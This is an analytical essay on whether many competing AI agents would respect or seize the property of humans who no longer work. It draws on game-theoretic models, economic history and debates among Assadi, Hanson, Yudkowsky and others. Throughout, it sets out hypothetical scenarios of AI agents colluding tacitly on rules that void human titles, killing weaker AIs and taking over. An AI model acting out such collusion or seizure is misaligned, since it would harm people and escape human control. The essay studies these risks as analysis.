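# Would competition among many AI agents protect human property from seizure?

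## What does it mean for many AI agents to hold power over human property?

An AI agent is a software system that pursues goals autonomously and can trade, sign contracts, operate machines and direct other programs. Today people own almost everything such systems work with, and the economy cannot run without human labour. Suppose instead that AI agents did nearly all the work and owned or controlled most capital, while humans kept a small share of the world's wealth, lived on the income from it and could not defend it. The agents could then take this wealth if they chose. Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether they would, and part of the disagreement is over how the number of agents would affect the outcome.

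Having more AI agents could make human property either more or less secure. Rival agents might restrain one another, whereas a single all-powerful system would have no rivals to restrain it. But rivals also seize things because they expect someone else to seize them first.

### How humans could end up as owners who do no work

Before AI agents can hold power over human property, human labour has to lose its economic importance. The Yale economist Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which computing power can perform all economically valuable work. As computing power expands, each person's wage approaches what the computing power needed to replace them could earn elsewhere, and labour's share of national income converges to zero. People may keep some inessential jobs, but growth no longer depends on those jobs. The essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (artificial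 general intelligence, or AI that can do the whole range of human mental work) argues that once AI replaces labour, society has less incentive to care about humans, and whoever already holds power becomes harder to dislodge.

As long as humans own the AI companies, the profits go to human shareholders. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) describes several ways this could end. Managers who want market share may hand decisions over to AI systems, the law may grant the systems personhood, or the systems may work through human "puppets" or take control by force. If the AI systems still respect human title to land and machines, the result is a dual economy, where humans and AI systems accumulate capital in parallel and the human share of the total gradually vanishes.

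Humans' share of total capital can shrink to almost nothing even as the amount they own grows. Suppose, for illustration, that humans and AI agents start with 100 units of capital each, and that human capital grows by 3 per cent a year and AI capital by 30 per cent. After thirty years the humans own 243 units, more than twice what they began with, but the agents own about 262,000, so the human share of the total is less than 0.1 per cent.

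*Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), an episode of Daniel Filan's AI risk podcast AXRP, describes a future in which humans live entirely on income from their property. Assadi, who works at the AI company Mechanize, imagines humans owning land, shares in existing companies and perhaps the firms that supply data and computing, but not the AI systems, which earn wages and hold property of their own. He expects AI systems to control most property largely regardless of what humans decide, because better workers earn more and invest what they earn.

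### What counts as an agent, and what counts as seizure

Human holdings here means the land, shares, bonds and other claims of humans who live on the income from them and no longer supply useful labour. Seizure means taking those holdings without the owner's consent, by force, by theft or by a change of law. Taxes that human voters impose on one another are outside this question, but a law that AI agents push through to void human titles would be a seizure. Taking only part of the holdings would also count. Filan, for example, asked Assadi about a war in which humans lose a tenth of their property. Falling behind others in wealth through slow growth or bad trades is not seizure, even if it leaves the owner just as poor.

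Coercive power is the ability to take from others or to stop them from taking, and it is distinct from wealth. *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* notes that owning something often means having a row in a database run by a state or a corporation. The state backs that row with its monopoly on violence, its capacity to monitor, and its will to enforce. A human who owns a great deal but has no influence over the enforcer therefore has wealth without the power to protect it.

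A world is multipolar if it has several AI agents with separate goals and none can overpower all the others together. A dominant agent is one AI system, or a set of copies pursuing one goal, that no rival can check. A world with a thousand agents is therefore not multipolar if one of them could defeat the other 999 together. Assadi concedes that his hopes for property fail in such a world, because an AI that leaps far ahead and can do everything it needs by itself "can just expropriate everybody else".

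Counting agents is harder than counting people because developers may be able to copy, fork and merge AI systems or run many instances side by side. *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* treats the natural boundaries of such systems as an open problem. For the present question, it makes sense to count goals. A thousand copies that serve one goal are one agent, because one copy taking a field from another does not set back their shared goal, so none of them has any reason to guard its property against the rest. Two copies of the same model are two agents if they work for rival owners and each tries to enrich its own. N is the number of agents counted this way.

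### The assumption that ownership lasts

Much of the recent argument began with *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, December 2025), an essay by an economist and a podcast host on who grows rich if ownership lasts. Trammell and Patel argue that accumulating capital used to lower the return on it and raise wages, because someone with two hands has little use for a third hammer. Under full automation, they argue, robots would stay useful as they multiply, so the share of income going to their owners would rise towards the whole, and those who save most and earn the highest returns would grow increasingly richer than everyone else. Even if everybody saved at the same rate and earned the same return, they think the Gini coefficient for income (0 when all incomes are equal, 1 when one person receives everything) might settle around 0.95. The highest figure on record for any country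 is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

Trammell and Patel's result depends on fortunes surviving for generations. Large wars and spendthrift heirs used to break fortunes up, so the result requires such shocks to cease, for instance because people use AI to "lock in a more stable world". In the essay, AI systems are things people own, and even the entrepreneurs of the future are "pieces of capital, owned and passed down". Trammell and Patel note that a ruling elite with a robot army could put down a revolution without popular support, and they do not think democracy would survive by default. But the threats they consider come mainly from human elites and tax havens, and much less from AI systems with goals of their own.

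Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz both criticised that gap. They objected that human legal systems assign property rights, and that an AI far more capable than any person need not obey those systems. *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, which criticises Trammell's essay among others, argues more generally that private property depends on power even among humans, so anyone who assumes stable property has already assumed something about who governs. It also warns against forecasts that rest on many assumptions of this sort. If ten considerations could each overturn a conclusion, and the conventional view of each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the conclusion holds in only 0.6 per cent of cases. That figure treats the ten as independent, which they probably are not (a world that protects property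 is likely to have working courts as well), but such forecasts remain doubtful even under a more generous calculation.

A reader commenting on Trammell and Patel's essay suggests that human-owned capital may shrink to almost nothing even without theft. Rapid change creates new forms of capital, outsiders cannot easily buy a share of all of them, and the AI systems would be better informed than humans in every trade.

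Trammell and Patel answer some of this fairly by saying that they are exploring what follows from a model of inequality. The derivation can be sound even if the condition fails, but the condition doesn't show whether a human shareholder's shares are safe. Growiec and colleagues are more open about this than most. After the dual economy they describe a further stage, in which the two sides come into conflict over energy, land or minerals, and the AI disregards human property rights and captures all physical capital. Human incomes would then be whatever the AI chose, possibly zero, and their own "humble redistribution policies" would be irrelevant. They say that all their later policy analysis assumes the world avoids this outcome, so it doesn't show how likely the outcome is or whether competition among AI agents would make it less likely.

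### Too small to be worth taking?

The simplest argument that humans would be safe is that AI agents would gain too little from seizing their property to start a fight over it. In the illustration above, AI agents have 262,000 units of capital and humans have 243. At 30 per cent growth a year, the agents would add 243 units to their own wealth in less than a day and a half.

An agent receives the day and a half of growth whether or not it seizes human holdings, so it has to compare the value of those holdings with the cost of taking them, not with its fortune. Let V be the value of the holdings to whoever takes them, and c the direct cost of taking them in force, damage and effort. If V is 243 and c is 10, the seizure yields a net gain of 233 units, whether the agent already has 1,000 units or a million. The richer agent may care less about the extra 233, but it still comes out ahead as long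 as it prefers more to less. The small size of human holdings therefore protects their owners only if c is greater than V.

A billionaire leaves a coin on the ground because the seconds spent picking it up could earn more elsewhere. Once c includes this forgone use of time, it is high for the billionaire. An AI agent may not have the same reason to ignore small gains. If it can start another copy of itself for the job, the forgone alternative is only the cost of running that copy. *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* makes this point about the price of labour, and it applies equally to theft.

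V depends on what the humans own. Trammell and Patel point out that a cheap family house in Kansas City plays no part in making computers, robots or energy, and that most of its value lies in an ageing building or in being near other people. An AI agent would gain little from seizing it. Some land is also cheap now but could become much more valuable. The price of the median American house buys over 400 acres of pasture in Montana, and natural resources earn only about 5 per cent of world income, but Trammell and Patel presume that this share will approach 100 per cent if solar panels and robot factories ever fill the world. A human landowner could be safe for a long time because the land is hardly worth seizing, and then lose that protection as land becomes scarce.

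The evidence on c is thinner. Assadi told AXRP that insurgencies show a weak group can raise the cost of defeating it. Filan added that humans would have more to wreck as the agents' equipment became more valuable, but that AI systems could also be far better at security. Trammell and Patel see some hope in ordinary people's ability to destroy things, which may remain a source of power after their work is no longer needed. The commenter on their essay was unconvinced, arguing that engineered viruses, the usual example, kill people but leave data centres running, and that rulers would have a motive to reduce a population that could threaten them. For shares and bonds, c may be lower still, since whoever controls the register can change the entry without a war. This evidence doesn't put a number on c, but none of it suggests that c would reliably exceed V.

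Another version of the argument from smallness relies on kindness. Sparing humans would require the agents to give up so little that even a faint concern for human welfare should be enough. In the transcript of a follow-up Q&A on the podcast Bankless, Yudkowsky agrees that a very tiny fraction of care would do, but denies that a tiny fraction is any easier to produce than the whole. He compares this to a computer that runs an old operating system most of the time and Windows 11 occasionally, which still requires somebody to write all of Windows 11. If he is right, the fact that the agents would give up little by sparing humans is little evidence that they would do so. If AI systems instead pick up some regard for people as a side effect of training, the argument regains much of its force, but it then depends on the agents' values and not on their number.

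### Where the number of agents comes in

The agents' wealth matters only when a seizure puts it at risk. If ten agents split the 262,000 units equally, N is 10 and each holds 26,200. One of them could take all the human holdings for a net gain of 233. If doing so carried a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing its own fortune, the expected loss would be 262, and an agent that weighs average outcomes would leave the humans alone. A dominant agent has no rivals who could impose that loss. Competition could therefore protect human owners without making their property harder to take, provided taking it is dangerous for some other reason.

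Five mechanisms affect whether it would be dangerous for many AI agents to hold power over human property, and whether rivalry among them might make seizure more tempting. Fear of precedent, an agent's worry that a seizure it allows today makes its own property less safe tomorrow, is central to Assadi's case for expecting restraint. A balance of power could protect human owners if each agent would rather block a seizure than let a rival grow strong on the proceeds. Free-riding, which means leaving a burden to others while sharing in the benefit, could protect humans by accident, since every agent might wait for another to bear c. The other two mechanisms could make seizure more likely. The agents may form a property order that leaves humans out, respecting one another's titles and agreeing, openly or tacitly, that human titles do not count. They may also race for unguarded assets if the loot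 goes only to whoever takes it, each moving early because it expects the others to.

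## Would a seizure from humans make other AI agents fear for their own property?

An AI agent that fears setting a precedent would leave human property alone to protect its own. It doesn't have to like humans or want their labour, so this fear could still protect people after their work had lost its value. But the agents would have to see a seizure from humans as a sign that their own property could be taken, and most of the dispute is about whether they would.

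### Robots as a country to retire in

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, made an early version of the case in "Prefer Law to Values", a 2009 post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He had recently attended a workshop where about two dozen experts mostly agreed that future robots must have the right values, which he thought missed the larger point. He argued that people who have to choose a new country ask whether they could prosper there and whether the law keeps theft and violence in check, rather than studying surveys of its citizens' values. People choosing where to retire may not even care whether the locals want their skills. Once robots are vastly more capable than people, Hanson argued, humanity will be in the retiree's position and will mostly need the robots to be law-abiding enough to respect its property.

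Hanson attached the condition that the robots "use the same law to keep the peace among themselves" as they use with humans, and his argument depends almost entirely on it. If one body of law protects both a robot's factory and a pensioner's bond, a robot can't void the bond without weakening the rule that guards its factory. If the robots keep separate rules for humans, a robot can void the bond without putting its own property at risk. A commenter on the post added that the law would also have to prevent any one machine from centralising power, which might be possible if AIs were plentiful and competed with one another.

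Hanson's book *The Age of Em* imagines a world in which ems, human minds copied from brains into computers, take over all the work. In a summary published by MIT IDE, a research centre on the digital economy, he says that all humans must quickly retire but are collectively rich and get richer fast. Ems that go on working must also retire, after a useful career of perhaps a century as they experience time. Ems typically run at 1,000 times human speed, so their century would take about five weeks on a human calendar. A working em that helped seize retired humans' property would therefore set a precedent for how retirees are treated only weeks before it retired itself.

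In Overcoming Bias' *Retiring Humans*, Hanson describes a talk he gave to about seventy retired people. Many of them thought that only empathy stops everyone else from killing retirees, or invading Mexico, and taking their stuff. Hanson thought there were economic reasons too, but these probably differ between his two examples. Almost every worker expects to be old one day and so has a stake in how society treats the old. Since hardly any Americans expect to become Mexican, the worry that they would be next is unlikely to be what keeps the United States from plundering Mexico. The cost of a war or the lost trade may deter it instead.

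Taxpayers also support pensioners they have never met, and many do so mainly because obeying the tax law is easier than emigrating or living as an outlaw. They might decide otherwise if the rate rose to 99 per cent. AI agents could likewise tolerate human owners if the cost was modest and the law suited the agents. But pensioners can vote, and most workers have parents who are or will be pensioners. Human owners might have no similar protection in an economy run by AI agents.

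### Ownership as a shared expectation

Assadi makes this argument most fully in *The case for AI property rights*. He treats secure ownership as a focal point, a rule that parties settle on because each expects the others to. An agent's land is safe because the other agents expect one another to leave it alone. A coalition that violently took everything from humans would weaken that expectation, and each member would have to worry that the next coalition would exclude it and take its property. Even a member that was never attacked would be worse off, because agents who fear confiscation work and invest less, which leaves less for everyone to buy. An agent that considers both effects may leave humans alone even when taking their property would be easy.

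Assadi thinks this could restrain even an agent that wants only to make paperclips, the stock example of an AI indifferent to people. It would compare how many paperclips it could expect to get by working, investing and buying them with how many it could expect from a risky revolution. He also doubts that respect for property is an innate human value that AI agents would lack. He notes that hunter-gatherers made skilled hunters hand over their kill, and ridiculed, shunned and sometimes murdered those who refused. If people came to respect large fortunes because it was useful, AI agents could do so for the same reason. But the hunter-gatherer example also shows that a society can last for a very long time under rules that give individual owners little protection.

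Assadi's main example is Alaska, whose total wealth, excluding federal property, he puts at roughly $1 trillion. The other forty-nine states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they could easily win a civil war if Alaskans resisted. Shared equally, the seized wealth would come to about $3,000 for each of the other Americans. Assadi grants that other Americans care about Alaskans, but he thinks the biggest reason they don't seize this wealth is that total expropriation would undermine trust in property and lead to economic catastrophe.

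Nobody has tried to expropriate Alaska, so the example can't show which of the possible reasons matters most. Filan pointed out on AXRP that Alaskans own guns and would make a war costly, and that he saw himself in much the same position as an Alaskan. Assadi agreed that the case was hypothetical and said he was not offering it as evidence.

Assadi offers evidence from War Communism, the Bolshevik policy of 1918 to 1921 that nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned crops from peasants and suppressed private trade. By the figures he gave AXRP, industrial output fell by 80 per cent, the grain harvest by 40 per cent and urban wages by about two-thirds, and Moscow and what is now St Petersburg lost almost 60 per cent of their population. Russia was also fighting a civil war just after a world war, so confiscation is unlikely to explain the whole collapse.

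War Communism is also a poor analogy for the seizure of human holdings. The Bolsheviks took grain from the peasants who grew it, and peasants who expect to lose their surplus have a reason to sow less. Humans who live on dividends have no labour to withdraw. It is therefore good evidence that robbing producers damages production, but weaker evidence about the effects of robbing people who only collect an income.

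The Portuguese Inquisition may be a closer match. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, quote the historian Pieter Emmer on how the Inquisition seized the assets of wealthy merchants it suspected of secretly practising Judaism. When it imprisoned a merchant, his foreign creditors couldn't recover their money, so foreigners became reluctant to do business with Portuguese merchants in general.

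AI agents could lose money in the same way even if none of them feared being next. For example, an agent that had lent to a human landowner would lose its collateral if the owner's title were seized. The risk of such losses protects humans only to the extent that AI agents have a financial interest in human property. The Portuguese victims were active traders with many creditors, whereas people living on an income might owe very little.

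Assadi also cites Martin Niemöller, the Lutheran pastor known for the lines that begin "First they came for", and concludes that to protect yourself you should avoid violating the rights of others. But Niemöller at first supported Hitler, and he became a dissident only when the regime began to target Christians of recent Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation. Fear of precedent has to arise before the first seizure to prevent it, and Niemöller's example shows that it can come too late.

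### When trade keeps the peace

Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, also want AI systems to be able to own property, make contracts and sue. But in their account, peace depends on trade between humans and AIs. They model humans and AIs as two players, each of which can attack the other or ignore it. If only one attacks, it gets a payoff of 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000, and if neither does, each gets 3,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up worse off than if neither had.

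Enforceable contracts also let the players trade. A completed trade is worth only 3 to each side, but they can repeat it indefinitely, whereas an attack ends the game. After 1,667 trades each side has earned 5,001, more than the 5,000 that the most successful attack would bring. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the preference for having a gain sooner, and say that in general including it would only increase the number of trades needed to make peace more profitable. That is true only of very patient players, because an endless series of 3s is worth less than 5,000 to anyone who values the next trade at less than 99.94 per cent of the current one. The payoffs are only illustrative, and players would need less patience if the gains from trade were larger.

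Human work also has to remain worth buying. Salib and Goldstein think it could remain so for longer than many people expect, even if AIs become better at everything. They compare this to a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She still saves money by paying an accountant $300, because she would give up $500 in fees to do it herself. But they concede that if humans have nothing left to offer, private law rights "will generate no human safety" and an AI's best strategy is to seize human resources at once.

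People who live off their property and supply no useful labour have already reached that point. In the model, an AI now earns 0 instead of 3 from each trade with them, so no number of rounds will add up to 5,000. Assadi's argument could still protect them, but it requires more than one AI agent. Salib and Goldstein treat all AIs as a single player. They suggest this may be realistic, because copies of the first human-level AI might share goals and act as one, and its arrival might crowd out investment in rivals.

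### How much fear is enough?

Suppose total wealth is 1,000, with humans holding 10 and ten AI agents holding 99 each, so V is 10 and N is 10. Let c be zero, which makes the seizure as tempting as possible. If the agents take the human holdings together and split them equally, each gains 1 and ends up with 100. Suppose the seizure also creates a new risk, p, that an agent will later lose everything in the same way. Its expected wealth is then 100 × (1 − p), which is less than the 99 it started with if p is above 1 per cent. A 2 per cent risk would therefore deter an agent that bases its decision on expected wealth.

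Slower growth could also deter a seizure. If nervous rivals invested less, and this cut the growth of an agent's wealth by just over one percentage point for one year, the agent would lose about as much as it had gained from the seizure.

With an equal split, this threshold stays the same however many agents there are. Two agents with 495 each would gain 5 each and break even at a risk of 1 per cent. The threshold does depend on the human share of total wealth. If humans held only 0.1 per cent, a risk of 0.1 per cent would be enough to cancel the gain. Fear of precedent could therefore protect humans better as they became relatively poorer, as long as the agents still saw a connection between human property and their own.

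The threshold is higher if one agent keeps everything it takes. One of the ten agents would then gain 10, and only a risk above about 9 per cent of losing its own property would deter it. Having more agents then weakens deterrence, because each has less to lose. With a hundred agents holding 9.9 each, an agent that seized the 10 would roughly double its wealth, and the risk would have to exceed 50 per cent to deter it.

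A dominant agent would hold 990 and could take the remaining 10 without any rival learning from its example, so p would be zero. In Assadi's argument, having at least one serious rival matters a great deal, but more rivals help only if they increase the risk each agent expects to face after a seizure.

A seizure from humans would make other AI agents more afraid for their own property only if it revealed a risk they didn't already expect. Agents that already expect their rivals to steal whenever they would gain from it would learn nothing new. Agents would also learn little if they thought humans had lost their property for a reason that could never apply to an AI.

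### Can agents cut off idle owners without alarming useful ones?

Filan raised this second possibility on AXRP. He argued that property rights are useful because they help economic agents coordinate and give them a reason to invest, but that by 2100, say, humans may do nothing useful. The agents could then take property only from owners who contribute nothing, and an agent with a job would have no reason to feel threatened. In the example, each agent would gain its 1 and p would stay at zero.

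Assadi replied that even the useful agents could expect to be useless one day. He imagined three groups of AIs, with "A" the weakest, "B" better and "C" the best, all with work to do. When progress leaves the A AIs with nothing to contribute, they will still own their savings, as humans do now in the same position. If the agents have by then adopted a rule that useless owners forfeit their property, the A AIs will lose theirs too. Assadi compared the rule to "He who does not work, neither shall he eat", which he said was bad for anyone planning to retire.

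In the example, an A agent would gain 1 now and lose its whole fortune later, which is a bad bargain if it still has the fortune when it becomes obsolete. But an agent that sees confiscation coming can spend its money first. One that wanted paperclips could turn its savings into paperclips just before it became obsolete, and would lose only the extra ones it could have bought by investing for longer. The threat of confiscation works best against agents that want to hold wealth long after they become obsolete.

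The reply also depends on AI continuing to improve. Filan suggested that designers might eventually exhaust the improvements that a given amount of matter allows. The last generation of AIs would then have no successors to fear. Assadi answered that changes in fashion or in how companies are organised could still make an agent obsolete. For example, the AIs best at making one children's bracelet might lose out when a different bracelet became popular. He called the wider argument speculative. A vague chance of going out of fashion is a weaker deterrent than near-certain obsolescence, and the most capable agents would have the least to fear.

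Agents must also last long enough to care about what happens after their working lives. In Hanson's summary at MIT IDE, most ems are short-lived copies that end or retire within hours. Such a copy has no old age to protect, unless it cares about another copy that does. Assadi would give property only to AIs whose desires persist across contexts, and he told AXRP that giving it to current systems such as Claude 4.5 Opus made no sense.

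An owner's goals could outlast any system that serves them. An agent running on an A model might move its goals and property to a C model and keep working. It would then never become an idle owner, so a rule that allowed seizure from idle owners wouldn't threaten it.

Assadi asked why humans couldn't be upgraded too, if AIs could. Filan thought upgrading humans would be harder, because developers can design an AI to be easy to improve and can inspect its training data, whereas evolution did not design the human brain for updates. Even a human mind running on a computer would have a structure that nobody designed. Assadi answered that upgrading humans wouldn't have to be as cheap as upgrading AIs, given how much capital humans would have at risk. That may be true, but people who upgraded themselves to work would no longer be idle owners. If AIs can generally upgrade and most humans can't,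 the rule affects almost only humans, and the weaker AIs have much less reason to oppose it. They would have no reason at all if the agents could agree that only humans forfeit their property.

Filan also tested the idea against the way people treat animals. If fear of precedent were strong, people who expect AI to surpass them should stop killing pigs, to help establish that the strong spare the weak. He guessed that people who work on AI risk are more often vegetarian than the general public, but that most aren't. Assadi admitted that people haven't behaved as the argument would predict, but replied that most have never thought about future AIs, whereas AI agents will know that others are coming. He added that animals don't observe a rule against killing either. Pigs have also never owned property, so eating them breaks no established rule. The comparison is therefore better evidence about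 whether such a norm would begin than about whether an existing one would survive. Even so, if Filan's guess is right, most people who have thought hard about being overtaken haven't acted on this fear.

### Agents that never expect to be next

Assadi argues separately that even agents that will always be among the best may hire or trade with weaker agents that fear obsolescence. Filan imagined top AIs doing 60 per cent of the work, weaker AIs 40 per cent and humans none. If the top AIs took human property, the weaker ones might strike or demand higher wages for fear of being next, and the extra cost could exceed the value of the property taken. This could restrain even a dominant agent if it still depended on others' work.

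Filan answered that the top AIs could kill the weaker ones and run more copies of themselves on the captured computers. Assadi thought the weaker AIs might destroy the computers first. He added that small models may always be best suited to some simple, repetitive jobs, so whoever killed the existing ones would have to build more. But the top AIs could build replacements that shared their goals and so had no reason to strike. The threat of a strike is strongest while replacing the weaker agents is slow or expensive.

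Filan also raised the danger of a chain reaction. Each AI might have only a 0.5 per cent chance of ever taking human property, but once one had done so, the others would have less reason to hold back. If the chances are independent, the chance of at least one seizure is about 5 per cent with ten such agents and about 63 per cent with two hundred. Assadi found this "somewhat concerning". He suggested that AIs might police one another, because a single breach could undermine the whole system. They would have to do so early, since an agent that already expects the system to collapse gains little by defending it.

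## Could AI agents respect one another's property and still take from humans?

AI agents could respect one another's property and still take from humans if they all understood that the rules protected only AIs. The agents' fear of setting a precedent for seizures from one another would then no longer protect human owners. But the agents would start out in a legal system that recognises human owners, so they would first have to replace that rule with one that protects only AIs.

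### Robbing a hen

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect AIs to have little trouble leaving humans out of their property agreements. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine two AIs dividing the world between themselves. Each promises to leave the other's things alone unless they first negotiate a trade. Neither has any reason to add that most of the Earth belongs to humans, because humans couldn't put up much of a fight. If one AI later takes something from a human, the other doesn't conclude that it is a thief, just as nobody thinks a man is a thief for taking eggs from a hen in his barn. Yudkowsky and Soares add that humans didn't respect the property of dodos, and until fairly recently didn't respect the property of humans from other cultures.

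Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions, which the mice make by running over a board with the options written on it. The human residents must obey. Yudkowsky and Soares think anyone could predict that the humans would end up with almost all the power, even though nobody could predict the date of the revolution or the form of the next government.

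The city of mice analogy fits a world where humans still own almost everything better than one where they own very little. If the mice owned one shed in a hundred, the residents might never bother to change the law. But the mice's small share would protect them only as long as their sheds were worth less than the effort of changing it.

It is harder to answer the comparison with farmers, who respect one another's property but take eggs from their hens. But hens never held title to their eggs, and AI agents would inherit registers that list human and AI owners side by side. To the agents, a human owner might at first seem more like a patient in a long coma who owns a flat. The patient can't work, bargain or resist, yet the neighbours would regard anyone who emptied the flat as a thief. This is partly because they pity the patient or can imagine being in the same position, and AI agents might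 do neither. Even so, the agents would have to stop seeing humans as owners before they could take from them as casually as a farmer takes eggs.

### Slavery and group identity

Some groups of people have respected one another's property while taking from outsiders. From the 1700s to the mid-1800s, white Americans enslaved black people while enforcing contracts and land titles among themselves. If everyone had been free to steal from everyone, almost everyone would have spent more on protection than they gained by theft. A rule that exposed only black people spared whites that expense, and many whites profited from it. Whites needed enough force to impose the rule and a marker that showed whom it protected, so that they didn't turn on one another. AI agents could plausibly have both, and it would usually be easy to tell an AI from a human.

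Slaveholders mostly took labour and freedom from people whom their law had never treated as owners, so slavery doesn't show that a powerful group will cancel property titles it already recognises. Powerful groups also don't always take sides according to the most visible differences. In the world wars, white Germans fought white Englishmen, and both sides looked for allies among much more distant peoples.

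Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, expected AIs with human-like minds to separate from humans. Responding to *The Age of Em* on Econlib in 2016, he argued that ems would develop a separate identity and social network within a few em generations, which could lead to ugly and even genocidal conflict. Ems would vastly outnumber biological humans, who would own most of the wealth and contribute nothing to the economy.

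Caplan also pointed out that ems would live through many generations during a single human one, so even a small risk of conflict in each could add up. At 1,000 times human speed, 1,000 em generations would pass in one human generation. If each had an independent 0.1 per cent risk of conflict, the chance of at least one conflict would be about 63 per cent. The risks might not be independent, though, because an em society that had kept the peace for hundreds of generations would probably have some lasting reason to do so.

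Caplan thought humans would remain in charge of robot-like AIs, so he thought people should fear human-like minds instead. Current systems don't fit neatly into either category. Wang, Gu and colleagues found in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) that language-model agents favoured their own arbitrary group over other agents, but that the bias vanished when the experimenters described the other group as human. Assadi, who is much more optimistic than Caplan, told AXRP that he didn't rule out "AI nationalist ideologies".

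### How agents could settle on a line without discussing it

AI agents could coordinate against humans without a formal agreement if each expected the others to treat human titles as void. The economist Thomas Schelling studied how people settle on such shared expectations, or focal points. Suppose two people each pick a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize only if they match. They would match one time in a hundred if they picked at random, but people often do much better by choosing a number that stands out, such as 1, 50 or 100.

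Physical boundaries can stand out in the same way. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* explains that Schelling thought armies could tacitly agree to stop at the water's edge, because any line further inland would be only a matter of degree. The distinction between AIs and humans could also serve as a boundary. Agents that voided every human title but no AI title would have an obvious place to stop, which they would lack if they voided only a tenth of human titles. Seizing all human property could therefore alarm AI owners less than seizing part of it.

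Existing law is also a focal point, with the advantage of already being in place. Goldstein illustrates the problem of switching with a game in which two sides choose between limited and total war. Each gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Holding back is the better choice for a side that thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. AI agents could likewise keep upholding humans' property titles simply because each expected the others to, then quickly abandon them once that expectation changed.

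Language models can already find some focal points without communicating. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. In the main comparison, models trying to match one another's answers did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where the answer that stood out often depended on human culture. Models from the same family coordinated better than a mixed group. The stakes were trivial, so the results don't show that models would agree on whom to rob. But they suggest that similar AIs could settle on a line between those whose property they respect and those they take from more easily than a varied population could, and that humans might not see where that line was.

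### Three rules that could replace existing property law

Assadi accepts that AI agents would abandon existing property law if they gained more from another rule than they lost by switching. He considers three alternatives: property rights for a single superintelligence, for the AIs that coordinate best, or for all AIs and no humans.

Under the first rule, the superintelligence would be a dominant agent. Assadi concedes that such an agent could take everything, but he doubts that one AI will pull so far ahead of the rest. He relies on a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, in which r is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If AIs do the research, better software also means more research, so progress explodes when r is above 1 and fizzles out when it is below 1. Assadi thinks r may have an even chance of being above 1. But past progress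 also relied on growing supplies of chips and data, whereas during an explosion the stock of chips would be fixed and AIs would have to produce their own data. He puts the chance of an explosion at 5 to 10 per cent, a personal guess based on estimates he calls extremely noisy. Yudkowsky and Soares consider whether a single AI will dominate "a hard call".

Under the second rule, AIs with superhuman coordination would respect only one another's property, much as humans respect one another's property but not that of ants. Assadi borrows a reply from the researcher Katja Grace, who argued that people don't trade with ants mainly because they can't communicate with them. Ants could do valuable work, such as cleaning pipes, if they understood the offer. Humans and AIs can communicate, so they could make agreements. But idle humans would have no services to sell and could offer only a promise to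 leave AI property alone. That promise would be worth little because they couldn't take the property anyway.

Assadi also compares Amazon with a man who sells ice cream on the beach. The man might not understand Amazon's corporate structure even after ten years of lessons, yet Amazon doesn't take his property. He is safe partly because Amazon doesn't run the police. If Amazon and a few similar companies controlled the courts, his safety would depend on what they agreed among themselves. Human owners might be in that position in an economy run by AI agents.

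Filan suspected that AIs would develop some form of coordination as far beyond humans as language is beyond ants, because he thought it would be a strange coincidence if humans already had every major technique. Assadi answered that some AIs might not master the new technique, and would then have reason to fear a rule that protected only those that had. AIs with many different levels of skill would also have to agree on the level required for protection, and there might be no obvious choice.

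The third rule avoids that difficulty because it depends only on whether the owner is an AI. Assadi replies that most natural divisions between groups don't lead to war, and that wars of extermination usually come from irrational ideology or from carrying out a threat to keep it credible. He sees no particular reason for the sides in a war to be AIs and humans rather than mixed coalitions, and doesn't think current AIs have an especially alien culture. The main exception is a world in which humans deny AIs any rights. Slave revolts have led to indiscriminate massacres of free people, as in Haiti in 1804, when Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the killing of all the French there. Giving AIs property would make the division between AIs and humans less natural.

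This argument is stronger against a war of extermination than against a quiet change in the law. American slavery shows that people can deny a group the law's protection for generations without exterminating it. "AIs only" is therefore the most serious threat of the three rules in a multipolar world.

### Why rational agents can fail to reach a deal

AI agents that wanted to take from humans would have to divide the proceeds and trust one another afterwards. Assadi points out that even fully rational parties can fail to agree, because they have private information or can't commit to keeping a bargain. People who expect AIs to coordinate easily often assume instead that coordination fails because people are irrational.

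Goldstein explains both problems with a model of two rivals who can divide a pot of resources or fight for all of it. Suppose the pot is worth 1, a fight would destroy a fifth of it, and each side has an even chance of winning. Each expects 0.4 from fighting, so both do better by splitting the pot equally. But if each has secret weapons and believes it would win 70 per cent of the time, each expects 0.56. No division of the pot can satisfy both, because together they want 1.12. Each could reveal its weapons, but its rival might then find a way to defeat them.

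Rivals may fail to reach a deal if they can't commit to keeping it, even when neither has secrets. This could happen if they are equal today but one will have a 90 per cent chance of winning next year. The rising rival can promise to keep splitting the pot equally, but next year it could expect 0.72 from a fight and would have good reason to demand more. The other may therefore prefer to fight now. The loot can also shift power. For instance, two agents might be unable to divide strategic territory because whoever held it would become strong enough to take the rest.

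These obstacles could protect human owners, since agents that don't trust one another with seized property may prefer to leave existing ownership in place. They could also lead agents to fight wars that destroy human property.

### Could AIs verify one another's honesty?

Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs could remove much of this distrust by inspecting one another's minds. If that proved hard, they could redesign themselves so that others could see they were trustworthy, or jointly build a third AI to represent their shared interests. Humans couldn't join such deals, because they would be unlikely to design a mind that the AIs trusted or to tell an honest proposal from one that would cheat them.

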